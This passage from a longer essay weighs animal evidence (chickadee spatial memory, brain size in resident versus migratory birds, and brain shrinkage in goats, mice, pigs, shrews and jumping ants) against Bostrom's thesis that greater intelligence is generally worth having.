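This was still an observational study of one group of birds in an extreme winter. A badly fed chick might grow up with both a poor memory and a weak body, and then die of the weakness rather than the poor memory. That explanation is less likely because, in another chapter of the thesis, signs of poor nutrition and stress during growth had only a limited effect on spatial memory. Some of the missing birds could have moved away rather than died, but mountain chickadees seldom move far once they have settled.

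*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) extended the evidence to whole lifetimes. The team tested 227 birds, which lived for 2.1 years on average and eight at most. Their statistical model predicts that birds with the best spatial memory live 3.1 years and those with the worst live 1.2. Individual lifespans varied widely around these predictions, partly because a good memory for seeds may give little protection from predators. Better memory was still associated with longer life among the 178 birds that had survived their first winter, so deaths in that winter alone do not explain the association.

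Mountain chickadees breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, so two more years of life could mean about 14 more eggs, though this is a rough estimate of the benefit and not a count of descendants. A 2026 study adds direct evidence on reproduction. Over three breeding seasons, around a third of the chicks had a father other than the male at their nest, according to eLife's summary, *Female chickadees look for cognitive skills in male partners*. Males with better spatial memory fathered more of these chicks, and these fathers had better memories on average than the males at the chicks' nests. Males with better memories also raised heavier chicks in their own nests. The researchers infer that females prefer such males, but they relied on paternity tests and did not observe the females choosing.

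Performance in the reversal test, however, did not predict which young birds survived the winter of 2016–17, and among the 207 birds with reversal scores in the later study it was not significantly related to lifespan. Welklin and colleagues point out that this does not fit the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the view that larger brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals against changing conditions. They suggest that chickadees instead use memory to make their surroundings more predictable, by storing food and knowing where it is.

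### When a good memory gets in the way

A lasting memory can make it harder to learn something similar later, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. Tello-Ramos, Branch and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial memory and cognitive flexibility trade-offs*, give the example of a restaurant cook, who benefits from forgetting each finished order because it could be confused with current ones. They argue that animals face a trade-off between keeping old memories and quickly forming new ones.

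Several food-storing birds fit this pattern. High-altitude mountain chickadees learned the first feeder better than low-altitude birds but did worse when the researchers moved the food. Clark's nutcrackers, known for remembering hidden seeds for a very long time, recalled a second list of food locations less well than the first. Florida scrub jays that did better in the first task tended to do worse after a reversal.

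Experiments on mice give better evidence of cause and suggest a mechanism. Mice that grew more new neurons in the hippocampus forgot more of what they had learned but did better in reversal tests. When researchers suppressed this growth, the mice remembered for longer but did worse in reversal tests. New neurons seem to disrupt the circuits that hold older memories. This mechanism may still fit high-altitude chickadees, which have more durable memories despite having more new neurons, because Freas found that new neurons made up about the same share of the total at each altitude.

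The trade-off is less clear among individual chickadees. Welklin and colleagues found no correlation between birds' scores in the first and second tasks, whereas a negative correlation would be expected if better memory always made a bird less flexible. *Memory in wild mountain chickadees from different elevations* (2018) reports that adults did better than first-year birds in reversal tests at both high and low altitudes, and suggests that selection may favour flexibility as well. Sonnenberg found the same difference between age groups but could not explain why reversal scores did not predict survival.

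These results suggest that durable memory sometimes reduces flexibility. When it does, the lost flexibility is part of ΔC, and its importance depends on how often the useful information changes. Hidden seeds stay where they are until the bird or a thief removes them, so a chickadee loses little by keeping old information during the winter. An animal whose food moved every few days could be better off forgetting old locations.

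### How typical the chickadees are

Carrie Branch, who led the 2026 study, told All About Birds that people are wrong to "think smarter is always better." The toutouwai of New Zealand also stores food, but it may depend less on memory than a chickadee does. It hides insects and other invertebrates for hours or days, in fewer places, and can find large prey even in the coldest months. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, published in 2025, contrasts its results on inheritance in toutouwai with the genetic evidence from chickadees. One explanation it offers for the difference is that selection on memory is weaker where forgetting a hiding place is less dangerous.

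Madden and colleagues made a broader comparison across 45 studies. Of the 211 relationships between cognition and fitness they reviewed, 48 were positive, 14 were negative and the rest were not significant. They had planned a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from different studies and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. After examining the data, they doubted that this would give robust conclusions, so they used vote counting, which compares the number of positive, negative and non-significant results.

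This method ignores effect sizes and can miss real effects. Suppose better memory improved survival in ten populations, but each study had only a 30% chance of detecting the improvement. On average, three studies would report a positive result and seven a neutral one, even though memory helped in all ten populations. The method can also count chance results as real effects. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five positive and five negative results in 211 tests. The 48 positive results far exceed that, so they are unlikely to be entirely due to chance, though selective publication could have inflated their number.

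Larger studies reported significant results less often than smaller ones, even though they should be better at detecting a real effect. This makes selective publication a serious concern, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they happen to overestimate an effect, and journals have historically been less willing to publish neutral results. None of the 45 studies had registered its analysis in advance, and registration would have made it harder to search the data for a positive finding.

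The estimated chance of a significant result was also higher when a study measured survival (43%) than when it measured reproduction (9%), although both estimates are uncertain. Madden and colleagues suggest that cognition can help an animal survive in several ways, such as finding food and avoiding predators. The results for reproduction may be weaker partly because lifetime counts of young were lacking. The chickadee research avoided much of this problem by following birds until they disappeared.

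Selection may have favored an ability in the past even if a study finds no effect of it today. If the ability was useful enough, every living member of the species may already have it, leaving no differences to compare. All 227 chickadees that Welklin and colleagues tested did better than chance, so the study compared adequate memories with excellent ones. It could not test what happens to a chickadee that can't remember places at all. Such a bird would probably die in its first winter.

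Noisy tests can also hide effects, and even an accurate test may measure an ability that contributes only slightly to survival. The chickadee feeder test is less open to the second problem because remembering which feeder holds food is much like remembering where a seed is hidden.

### A particular memory or intelligence in general

Most of the chickadee evidence suggests selection for one kind of memory, memory for places. The birds in the harshest places have a larger hippocampus but not a larger forebrain, and memory for places predicts survival but reversal learning does not. Harsh conditions do not seem to favour every kind of learning in other birds either. *Elevation-related difference in serial reversal learning ability in a nonscatter hoarding passerine* found that great tits, which do not scatter food stores, were more accurate at reversal learning if they came from the lower, milder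 of two sites.

Some findings suggest broader abilities. The American bird conservation group Audubon describes an experiment in which 24 young chickadees had to pull a cotton plug out of a clear tube to reach a waxworm. Birds from higher altitudes learned this much faster, though persistence or hunger could have contributed. Benedict, Heinen and colleagues (2023) found that wild chickadees could learn an abstract rule in a foraging task, but not the timing of food that moved from day to day. That result shows that chickadees can do more than remember hiding places, but not that selection now favours birds that are better at learning rules.

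The review also offers some support for general intelligence. Studies of broad abilities such as problem-solving were about 26 percentage points more likely to report a significant link with fitness than studies of specific abilities. Selection may act on broad abilities directly, or the link may come from any one of the specific abilities that a problem-solving test draws on. Only 17 of the 211 relationships involved a measure of general cognitive ability, too few to settle the question.

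In chickadees, selection seems to favour a specific kind of memory suited to a specific problem. Better spatial memory helps the birds survive, which supports Goal Realization for one cognitive ability in one way of life. There is much less support for the idea that an animal benefits from becoming more intelligent in every respect, because being better at relearning did not detectably lengthen the same birds' lives.

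## Birds and mammals that face lean seasons

Remembering where they stored seeds helps chickadees survive mountain winters, but many animals in the same ranges survive in other ways. Marmots hibernate on the fat they put on in summer, grouse eat conifer needles, and many songbirds migrate. All of these animals face the same shortage, so comparing them can show how useful greater cognition is when other solutions are available.

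If flexible behaviour protects animals, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis proposes, lean seasons should favour larger brains. The expensive brain hypothesis predicts smaller brains, on the grounds that large ones evolve only where animals can feed them.

### Larger brains in new and variable places

Some of the best evidence for the cognitive buffer hypothesis comes from birds that people introduced outside their native ranges. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues compared the outcomes of more than 600 introductions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish lasting populations, apparently because they invented new ways of feeding more readily. Their brains had evolved before they arrived, so the new surroundings cannot have caused the difference.

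*Smart Moves* reports the same pattern among introduced reptiles and amphibians in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, however, species with smaller brains did better, perhaps because food was too scarce there to support a large brain.

People do not choose species for introduction at random, and a species released in large numbers has more chances to succeed. In *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds*, Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe (2015) compared 93 sites in Oslo with the surrounding forest and farmland and found that numbers can matter a great deal. The birds that were common around the city were also common in it, and brain size did not predict which species lived there.

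In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (2017), Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero tested the hypothesis on wild populations. They used a survey in which volunteers have counted North American birds every year since 1966. For each of 126 land species, they estimated how much the population fluctuated from year to year, after allowing for long-term trends and differences between observers. Large-brained species had fairly stable populations everywhere, while small-brained species had less stable populations where the environment was more variable.

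This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is indirect. A population can be stable because its adults survive well or because it breeds steadily, and the survey does not distinguish between the two. The traits in the statistical model together accounted for only about 22% of the variation in stability. A further check on the 27 species with no long-term population trend gave a similar result, of borderline significance.

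The cognitive buffer hypothesis also claims that variable environments caused larger brains to evolve. To test this, Fristoe and colleagues classified 1,288 non-migratory bird species by whether their brains were large or small and whether their habitats were stable or variable. They then used the birds' family tree to estimate how readily lineages had moved from one group to another. If variability had caused larger brains to evolve, small-brained lineages should have evolved large brains more readily in variable habitats than in stable ones. They had not, wherever the researchers drew the line between large and small or between stable and variable. But large-brained lineages had moved into variable habitats more readily than small-brained ones.

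An earlier study by Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, also found larger brains in more variable environments, across more than 1,200 species. But its reconstructions were consistent with brains growing after birds entered seasonal regions, though the researchers acknowledged that the birds might already have had large brains when they arrived. The 2017 analysis deserves more weight because it compared these two histories directly. Parrots and hornbills evolved large brains without any apparent exposure to harsh climates, but they may have faced a different kind of variability, since they often have to find trees that fruit at different times and places.

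If Fristoe and colleagues are right, many birds evolved large brains for reasons other than variable climates and only later benefited from them there. That supports the idea that cognition is useful in many situations, including some that had no part in its evolution, more than the idea that a difficult environment usually makes a lineage more intelligent.

### Two ways to live through the same winter

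Grouse live all year in some of the coldest and least predictable places, and they have some of the smallest brains for their size of any birds. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, investigated whether such birds were exceptions. They grouped 1,280 resident species into six climatic regions. In most of the world, relative brain sizes roughly followed a bell curve. In the regions with the harshest winters, relatively large and small brains were both unusually common, and almost no species had intermediate ones. They compared this pattern with 10,000 random samples from the worldwide list and concluded that it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

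The large-brained residents of these regions eat high-quality food and raise relatively few young. Many of them get through the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between methods of hunting. The small-brained residents can live on buds, twigs and needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow but so fibrous that a bird needs a large gut to digest them. Their large bodies cope better with cold and fasting, and they lay many eggs, so their populations can recover after a deadly winter. Botero said in WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019) that brains "are not evolving in isolation".

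The link with diet is less secure than the link with reproduction. It was no longer statistically significant when Fristoe and Botero calculated relative brain size differently, and they inferred gut size from what the birds ate. The role of winter has better support, because 623 migratory species, which spend the winter elsewhere, showed no gap in the middle of the range of relative brain sizes.

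Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is the worst size to have in these places. It uses energy that could have gone into a larger gut or more eggs, but doesn't make the animal clever enough to find food reliably in winter. They illustrated this with hypothetical curves and did not estimate the drawbacks and benefits from data.

If they are right, the break-even rule needs a qualification. Suppose that, with all costs included, a small-brained bird leaves 2 surviving young on average, a medium-brained bird 1.2 and a large-brained bird 2.2. The large brain is best, but a small-brained population could not easily evolve one, because selection would work against slightly larger brains. An agent that could plan ahead would not be stuck in the same way.

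Fristoe and Botero think that both large-brained and small-brained bird lineages acquired their main traits in milder climates, then spread into harsher places or stayed put as the climate around them changed.

### Why shortage makes a large brain expensive

The expensive brain hypothesis would explain why a bird might not be able to sustain both a large gut and a large brain. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) review the evidence for it in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*. The hypothesis is based on the brain's high energy use. In a resting adult human, the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy, largely for signalling between neurons. A growing brain needs even more energy for its weight and can use more than half of a young animal's energy intake.

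The brain needs a steady supply of energy even in lean times, because a temporary interruption can damage it. Stored fat helps for a while, but the fuel the body makes from it can meet only about 60–70% of the brain's needs. Brain size therefore depends on how much energy an animal can reliably get in the worst part of the year, such as winter, even if its average supply is high.

In a hypothetical example, two species have brains that each need 20 kilojoules a day. One species finds 100 kilojoules of food every day. The other finds 150 a day for half the year and 50 a day for the other half, so its average is also 100. The first species' brain always uses a fifth of its food, while the second's uses two-fifths during the lean months, when the animal may also need extra energy to keep warm.

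A lineage can sustain a larger brain by permanently taking in more energy. Fruit, insects and meat provide more usable energy than grass or leaves. Among primates, bats and rodents, species that eat these richer foods have larger brains on average. Humans use up to 800 more kilocalories a day than the other great apes.

The alternative is to spend less energy on something else. Aiello and Peter Wheeler's 1995 proposal about the smaller guts of human ancestors is known as the expensive tissue hypothesis. It is narrower than the expensive brain hypothesis, which allows for savings anywhere in the body or in reproduction. The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, and *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* describes the same trade-off among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika. But Heldstab and colleagues found little or no evidence of it across birds or mammals,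 which is another reason for caution about the grouse.

There is broader evidence that larger-brained animals save energy on reproduction. Larger-brained mammals, birds, amphibians and fish tend to breed later and less often than their smaller-brained relatives. Help with raising the young can reduce the burden of reproduction, but apparently only if it is dependable. Among mammals, larger brains are associated with care from fathers, who help consistently, but not with care from other group members, who may help less when food is short.

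### Hibernation, fat and migration

Hibernation is a severe test of the expensive brain hypothesis because hibernators eat little or nothing for months. *Hibernation constrains brain size evolution in mammals* (2018) compared 1,104 mammal species and found that hibernators had smaller brains for their body size than other mammals, after controlling for several possible confounding factors. Food shortages seem to have a similar effect on some mammals that stay active. Bornean orang-utans, which endure long gaps between good fruiting seasons, have reduced brains, and so did some extinct mammals that could not leave small islands when food ran out.

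Energy may not fully explain why hibernators tend to have smaller brains. *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?* raises the possibility that brains lose learned skills during long periods of cold. If so, a larger brain would benefit hibernators less, as well as being harder to supply with energy. The evidence for such losses is mixed, and comparing brain sizes cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

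Hibernators survive well with the intelligence they have. Turbill, Bieber and Ruf found that their annual survival is about 15% higher than that of similar-sized mammals that do not hibernate. Most hibernating species have a higher monthly survival rate while hibernating than while active, probably because a motionless animal in a burrow meets few predators.

Stored fat can also substitute for finding food. Comparisons that each covered more than 100 mammal species found that those with more body fat tended to have smaller brains. Fat protects an animal from starvation, which reduces its need for a clever brain, but the extra weight makes movement take more energy and escape harder. Fat also adds to body weight, so it can make a brain look small for the body. Ana Navarrete and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by leaving fat out of the body weight, and still found the negative relationship.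 Humans are an exception, with very large brains and plenty of fat. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that efficient walking on two legs and a rich diet from hunting and gathering made this combination possible.

Migratory birds and bats avoid the shortage by leaving, and they have smaller brains than related species that stay. The birds that fly farthest have the smallest brains. Long flights use a lot of energy, which leaves less for the brain, and a bird that winters somewhere warm has less need to find food hidden in the snow. In the North American survey, migratory species had stable populations in every kind of environment, much like large-brained species.

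In each of these cases, the animal has another way to survive the lean season, which reduces the benefit of greater intelligence (ΔB in the break-even rule). For example, a marmot hibernating in January has no use for a better memory of where food is.

### Warm bodies and large young

Seasonal shortage is only one limit on the energy available to a brain. Song and colleagues looked for broader limits across vertebrates. Fishes with complex social lives have much smaller brains, relative to body size, than birds and mammals with the simplest diets and societies. The benefits of a larger brain could not alone explain this difference, so the researchers examined how animals supply the energy that brains need.

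A growing brain uses energy long before it can help a young animal find food. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, point out that parents can solve this problem by supplying the energy. They therefore expected species with larger newborns to have larger adult brains, but only where parents protect or feed their eggs or embryos. Their analysis of 2,580 species broadly confirmed this. Across whole classes, the relationship held in birds, mammals and the cartilaginous fishes, which include sharks and rays. It was absent among cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs.

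Body temperature was also related to brain size. When a cold-blooded animal cools down, its brain's energy use falls much less than the rest of its body's, so the brain takes a growing share of the total. Cold and fluctuating temperatures also make brains work less well. In a sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies tended to have larger brains, and the effect was stronger in species with large newborns. Within single classes, the relationship was always positive but statistically significant only in birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes.

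According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025), constant body warmth presumably evolved because it allowed mammals to be active at night and birds to fly farther. Better thinking was probably not the reason, since their brains could grow so large only after they became warm-blooded. A lineage that would have benefited from more cognition may therefore have lacked it for a very long time because its body could not support a larger brain.

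### What these comparisons leave uncertain

Some of these correlations fit both hypotheses. For example, *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* compared 384 species and found that larger-brained birds live longer. The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts this because clever birds should avoid more dangers. The expensive brain hypothesis can also explain it, because birds that develop and breed slowly due to the energy their brains need must live longer to raise enough young.

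Heldstab and colleagues warn against mistaking the consequences of a large brain for the reasons it evolved. If a brain grew because it helped with finding food but also improved social skills, biologists could wrongly conclude that social life had driven its growth. Family trees help biologists work out which change came first, as in the study of variable habitats, but using them requires reconstructing ancestors that nobody has observed. Results also depend on which factors a study includes. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that the way chicks develop and the way birds forage had clear effects on brain size across birds as a whole.

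Patterns across species may also not hold within a single species. Mammal species with higher resting metabolic rates tend to have larger brains, which suggests that more energy allows a larger brain. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* describes mice bred for high or low metabolic rates. The high-rate mice had better cognitive abilities but did not have larger brains. Song and colleagues likewise found no direct effect of metabolic rate on brain size in birds or mammals after accounting for body temperature. Extra energy might therefore improve cognition by supporting more active neurons, which comparisons of brain size would miss.

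### When flexible behaviour pays for itself

A harsh, changeable season can make flexible behaviour more useful and a large brain harder to fuel. Suppose a larger brain needs an extra e kilojoules a day during the shortage and helps the animal find an extra f. If f is greater than e, the animal gains more energy from the larger brain than the brain uses, even in the worst months. If f is smaller, the animal has to save the difference elsewhere.

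The value of f depends on whether there is food that a cleverer animal could obtain and others could not. A chickadee in winter can retrieve thousands of hidden seeds if it remembers where they are, and other large-brained birds can find carcasses or switch to different prey. The benefit of flexible behaviour is therefore most likely to outweigh the effect of shortage where good and bad periods alternate and an animal can store food from one for the other, or where the lean season still offers rich food that is hard to find. Shortage is more likely to have the larger effect where there is almost nothing to eat, or where the only food is poor and easy to find, like the conifer needles that grouse eat in winter.

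A larger brain can also help an animal in ways that bring in no food, such as escaping predators. Heldstab and colleagues argue that the gain in survival or reproduction must then be large enough to outweigh the extra energy the brain uses. That is less likely for small animals that predators often kill however clever they are, because they may die before a slow-growing brain has helped them enough to make up for that energy.

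Almost every animal needs a way to survive shortage, whatever else it does, so this need resembles the widely shared instrumental goals in Bostrom's thesis. Greater cognition helps some animals meet it well. For many others, a larger brain would take energy from the gut, the eggs or the long migration that already gets them through the winter.

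## Animals whose brains became smaller

Animals that lost brain tissue provide more direct evidence than a small-brained grouse, whose lineage may never have had a larger brain. Some lineages evolved smaller brains over many generations, while in other species each individual's brain shrinks during its own life. In both cases, under the break-even rule, the benefit of the tissue (ΔB) may have fallen or its cost (ΔC) may have risen.

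### Goats and foxes on islands

The Balearic cave goat, *Myotragus*, lived on Majorca and Menorca until people arrived a few thousand years ago. The palaeontologists Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà reported in 2004 that its brain was about half the size of those of similar-sized members of the cattle, sheep and goat family. The goat had no mammalian predators, and it could not leave when food ran short. The usual explanation is therefore that a larger brain became less useful and its energy needs became harder to meet. This is an inference from the goat's surroundings, and it is hard to separate the two causes using fossils.

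The Channel Island fox, which lives on six islands off California, does not fit the view, often held by biologists, that smaller brains are a normal result of life on islands. It is about two-thirds the size of its mainland relative, the gray fox. In *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025) estimated brain size by filling 287 skulls of the two species with glass beads. On five of the six islands, the foxes had a higher encephalization quotient (EQ) than gray foxes.

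EQ can rise even as brains get smaller. If an animal's body mass halves over generations, its brain has to shrink by about 37% for its EQ to stay the same, because 0.5^0.667 is about 0.63. If the brain shrinks by less, EQ rises. The fox result therefore shows that most of these populations kept more of their brain than the island rule predicts, but it does not show that selection made them more intelligent.

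Only the foxes of San Nicolas, the most isolated of the six islands, had a lower EQ than gray foxes. Schoenberger and colleagues suggest that food and other resources there are too limited for a larger brain to be worth the energy it uses. That would be a rise in ΔC, but their evidence comes from skulls, not measurements of food. San Miguel is even smaller than San Nicolas, yet its foxes have a high EQ. The San Nicolas reduction was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared brain mass as a percentage of body mass.

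### Mice in thin air

High mountains also make a brain harder to supply, because small mammals need more oxygen to keep warm in the cold and the air contains less of it. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, measured the braincases of 113 rodents from North America and Africa. After allowing for skull length, North American *Peromyscus* mice from 4,350 metres had smaller braincases than those from 430 metres. African *Otomys* rats showed the same pattern. A third group showed no significant difference, but it included only 11 skulls.

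The team also examined *Peromyscus* mice born in a laboratory at sea level to parents from each altitude. The difference was even larger among these mice, so it is probably inherited. Wild mountain mice had larger braincases than laboratory-born mice of the same ancestry, possibly because low oxygen makes the brain swell. If so, the swelling makes the evolved reduction look smaller in wild mice than it is.

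The most likely cause is a rise in ΔC, although Nengovhela and colleagues say only that their measurements are consistent with it. They did not test whether the mountain mice had lost any cognitive ability. Differences in habitat or predators could also have changed ΔB. Altitude does not have this effect on every animal. Mountain chickadees from higher sites have more neurons in the hippocampus, and birds generally tolerate thin air better than mammals.

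### Pigs on farms and back in the wild

Research from the 1970s and 1980s suggested that pigs had lost up to 40% of their brain size through domestication, more than any other domestic mammal. Farmers give domestic animals food, shelter and protection from predators, so the animals have less need to solve these problems themselves. Domestication is a possible parallel to AI development, because people decide which individuals breed.

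The true loss is probably smaller. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* (Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues, 2024) reports, from scans of 92 adult skulls, that mainland European pigs had brains about 18% smaller than those of hunted wild boars. Even this figure is uncertain, because brain size differed significantly across the wild, captive, feral and domestic groups as a whole, but not in direct comparisons between hunted boars and the mainland breeds.

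There are two main explanations for a reduction in pigs' brain size. Selection may have stopped maintaining abilities that pigs no longer needed, which would be a fall in ΔB. Or breeders may have favoured fast growth, large litters and more meat, which would be a rise in ΔC because these traits compete with the brain for energy.

A related experiment tested whether an easy life alone shrinks a pig's brain. Researchers caught wild boar piglets at six months old and raised them in captivity until they were about two. Cucchi and colleagues expected them to have smaller brains than hunted boars because they had regular meals and little ground to learn. Their median brain volume was 6% larger, though not significantly so in statistical terms. Brain growth was also much the same in a 100-square-metre stall as in an enclosure 30 times that size. If domestic pigs have smaller brains, generations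 of breeding are therefore a more likely cause than a lack of challenges during each pig's life.

Cucchi and colleagues also expected pigs that returned to the wild to regain larger brains. Australia's feral pigs descend from domestic pigs that settlers brought from the late eighteenth century onwards. Their brains were still 14% smaller than those of wild boars and did not differ significantly from those of domestic pigs. The researchers suggest that food shortages and drought kept their brains small. On this view, cognition became more useful again in the wild, but energy was too scarce to support a larger brain.

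That explanation is conjecture, and French wild boars may be a poor guide to the brain size of the feral pigs' wild ancestors, because some of those ancestors probably came from China and Timor. Most domestic animals that return to the wild seem to keep their smaller brains, but feral mink, the feral pigs of Sardinia and Australian dingoes are exceptions. The reduction is therefore sometimes reversible, though biologists cannot yet predict when.

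### What happens to the sea squirt's brain

The sea squirt, an example Bostrom uses, loses brain tissue within its lifetime. In the popular story, the larva eats its brain after settling because it no longer needs one.

The sea squirt larva has a very small brain to begin with. It is about a millimetre long and has about 170 neurons in its central nervous system, according to *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate*. It uses them to swim away from light, orient itself by gravity and respond when the light dims. After a few days it settles, its tail disappears and most of these neurons die.

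The story leaves out the nervous system that replaces them. The larva carries groups of immature cells that take no part in swimming and later produce most of the adult's neurons. *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate* (Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some adult neurons start to form before the larva settles. The researchers made certain larval cells produce a fluorescent protein that changes from green to red under ultraviolet light, and turned it red before metamorphosis. Afterwards, they found cells with the red protein in the young adult's brain. Some of these cells probably become the neurons that control the flow of water through the gill slits.

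An adult sea squirt feeds by drawing water in through one tube, or siphon, filtering out food and expelling the water through another. *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A* (Osugi, Sasakura and Satake, 2017) traces 18 main nerves from the brain to the siphons and body wall, and others that reach the gut and ovary. In *The Fox, the Shrew, and You*, the neuroscientist Rogier Mars explains that the brain helps control how much water the animal takes in, which increases when the water contains little food. NeuroDojo's *Eating your own brain* (2010) quotes a scientific review that describes adult brains as "an order of magnitude larger than those of their larvae".

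Bostrom says the sea squirt larva digests its cerebral ganglion, but that term usually refers to the adult's brain. The larva mostly loses circuits for swimming, which provide almost no benefit once its tail is gone. It then grows a larger brain suited to life in one place, so it is a poor example of an agent giving up intelligence. Bostrom's general point does not depend on this example, because other animals do reduce their brains during their lives.

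### Shrews in winter

The common shrew is a better example. It lives for about 18 months at most and usually experiences only one winter, during which it stays active. Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues (2018), in *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew*, measured the brains of 30 shrews from southern Germany, ten from each of three stages of life. Adjusted for body size, the brains of winter shrews were 16.1% smaller than those of young shrews in summer. Brains were 9.8% larger in spring than in winter, so the shrews regained about half of what they had lost. These figures compare group averages because the researchers could measure each brain only once.

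The changes varied widely between brain regions. The neocortex shrank by 27.7% and hardly regrew, while the hippocampus shrank by 9.5% and recovered most of its volume. An earlier study found no change in the number of cells in the shrew hippocampus, so neurons there may shrink or lose some of their branches rather than die.

Winter shrews also learn spatial tasks less well than young shrews in summer or adults in spring. This loss of ability is therefore at least partly reversible, even though the neocortex stays small.

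Shrews' brains may shrink in winter because food is scarce, which raises ΔC, or because shrews keep smaller territories then and have less to remember, which lowers ΔB. Lázaro and colleagues reasoned that if saving energy were the main cause, regions that use little of it, such as the thalamus, should shrink least. Yet the thalamus shrank by 27.9%. If lower demands were the main cause, the hippocampus and the cortex should shrink most. The neocortex did shrink a great deal, but the hippocampus shrank by less than the brain as a whole.

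Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern, and both causes may contribute. The liver and spleen also change size with the seasons, which suggests that saving energy is at least part of the reason. Nerve cells use energy even when idle, and those that can transmit more information use more. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) found that the light-sensing cells of large, fast flies could transmit about five times as much information as those of fruit flies, but used about 20 times as much energy in complete darkness.

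Black-capped chickadees are a clearer case of a fall in ΔB. Their hippocampus is about 17% smaller in the season when they are not storing food and have fewer hiding places to remember.

### Ants that shrink and regrow their brains

The most fully reversible brain shrinkage occurs in the Indian jumping ant, *Harpegnathos saltator*. When a colony's queen dies, workers compete to replace her in contests that can last 40 days, jabbing one another with their antennae. The winners start laying eggs, and their ovaries grow to about five times their original size. Clint Penick and colleagues reported in 2021 that these breeders had brains 19% smaller than those of foraging workers, although news reports often said up to 25%.

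Penick told Live Science (*To become queen, these ants shrink their brains and balloon their ovaries*) that the largest changes were in the central brain and the optic lobes, which process vision. Breeders generally stay inside the dark nest, where other ants feed and defend them, so they no longer need to hunt. This resembles Bostrom's exception for an agent with reliable expert advice, because the breeder's nestmates now do the work that once required it to have a larger brain.

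ΔC probably rises too, since energy that goes to the brain can't go to eggs. This is less certain, because the Taipei Times (2021) reports only that researchers "suspect" the change diverts resources to egg production.

To test whether the change was reversible, Penick's team took two breeders from each of 30 colonies and isolated one of each pair, chosen at random, for several weeks. When the isolated ants returned, workers seized and held them for hours or days, as Farah (2021) describes in *These ants can shrink and regrow their brains*. The ants then became workers again. Six to eight weeks later, their ovaries had shrunk, they were producing venom again and their brains had returned to the size of a forager's.

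The team chose the ants at random, so earlier differences between them are unlikely to explain the regrowth. Researchers think the stress of being held sets off chemical changes that turn the ant back into a worker, so the experiment does not show that harder tasks make the brain grow. Natural selection may have linked brain size to an ant's role because the role reliably indicates which abilities it will need.

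Breeders also live much longer. *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants* reports a median lifespan of about 1,100 days for breeders, 217 for ordinary workers and 188 for breeders that became workers again. In birds, by contrast, species with larger brains tend to live longer. The smaller brain probably does not prolong the ants' lives, but it does not prevent a long life in a protected nest.

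### Refutation or exception

Bostrom's version of the convergence thesis allows for exceptions like these, so they do not refute it. For the mountain mice, a larger brain probably takes too many resources. The breeding ants have nestmates to do the work for them, and may also be saving energy. These cases do count against the stronger claim that greater intelligence is worth having in every situation.

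Exceptions can weaken a general claim if they are common. Food shortages and dependable help from others are ordinary conditions, and both seem able to make a smaller brain the better option. It is hard to say how often they do, because biologists study these species precisely because their brains shrank. The cases therefore cannot show how often brains shrink compared with how often they grow.

Any loss can be explained afterwards as an exception, so the break-even rule has to predict where brains will shrink before anyone measures them. Its record is mixed. It would have given good reason to expect smaller brains in mountain mice, which live with scarce oxygen, and in breeding ants, which have an easier life. But similar reasoning led researchers to expect smaller brains in captive boars and larger ones in Australia's feral pigs, and they found neither. Expecting smaller brains where food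 is scarce would also have been wrong for five of the six island fox populations. The rule may still be correct in these cases, but biologists do not yet know enough about the benefits and drawbacks of larger brains to apply it reliably.

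## Apes, crows, octopuses and the growth of the human brain

Cave goats, mountain mice and breeding ants suggest that a smaller brain can be an advantage, but brains may still have grown far more often than they shrank. The best biological case for a general tendency towards intelligence rests on two observations: complex cognition has evolved several times in distantly related animals, and many living birds and mammals have much larger brains for their size than any known vertebrate of 100 million years ago. If selection for cognition explains both, greater intelligence would be useful in many ways of life, as Bostrom's argument implies.

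### Separate origins of complex cognition

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, such as wings in birds and bats. Roth (2015) argues in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence* that high intelligence arose independently in several groups of insects, in octopuses, in fishes such as cichlids, in crows and parrots, and in whales, elephants and primates. High intelligence always depends on brain centres that combine information from several senses. In primates this centre is the cerebral cortex, in birds the pallium (the outer part of the forebrain), in octopuses the vertical lobe and in insects the mushroom bodies.

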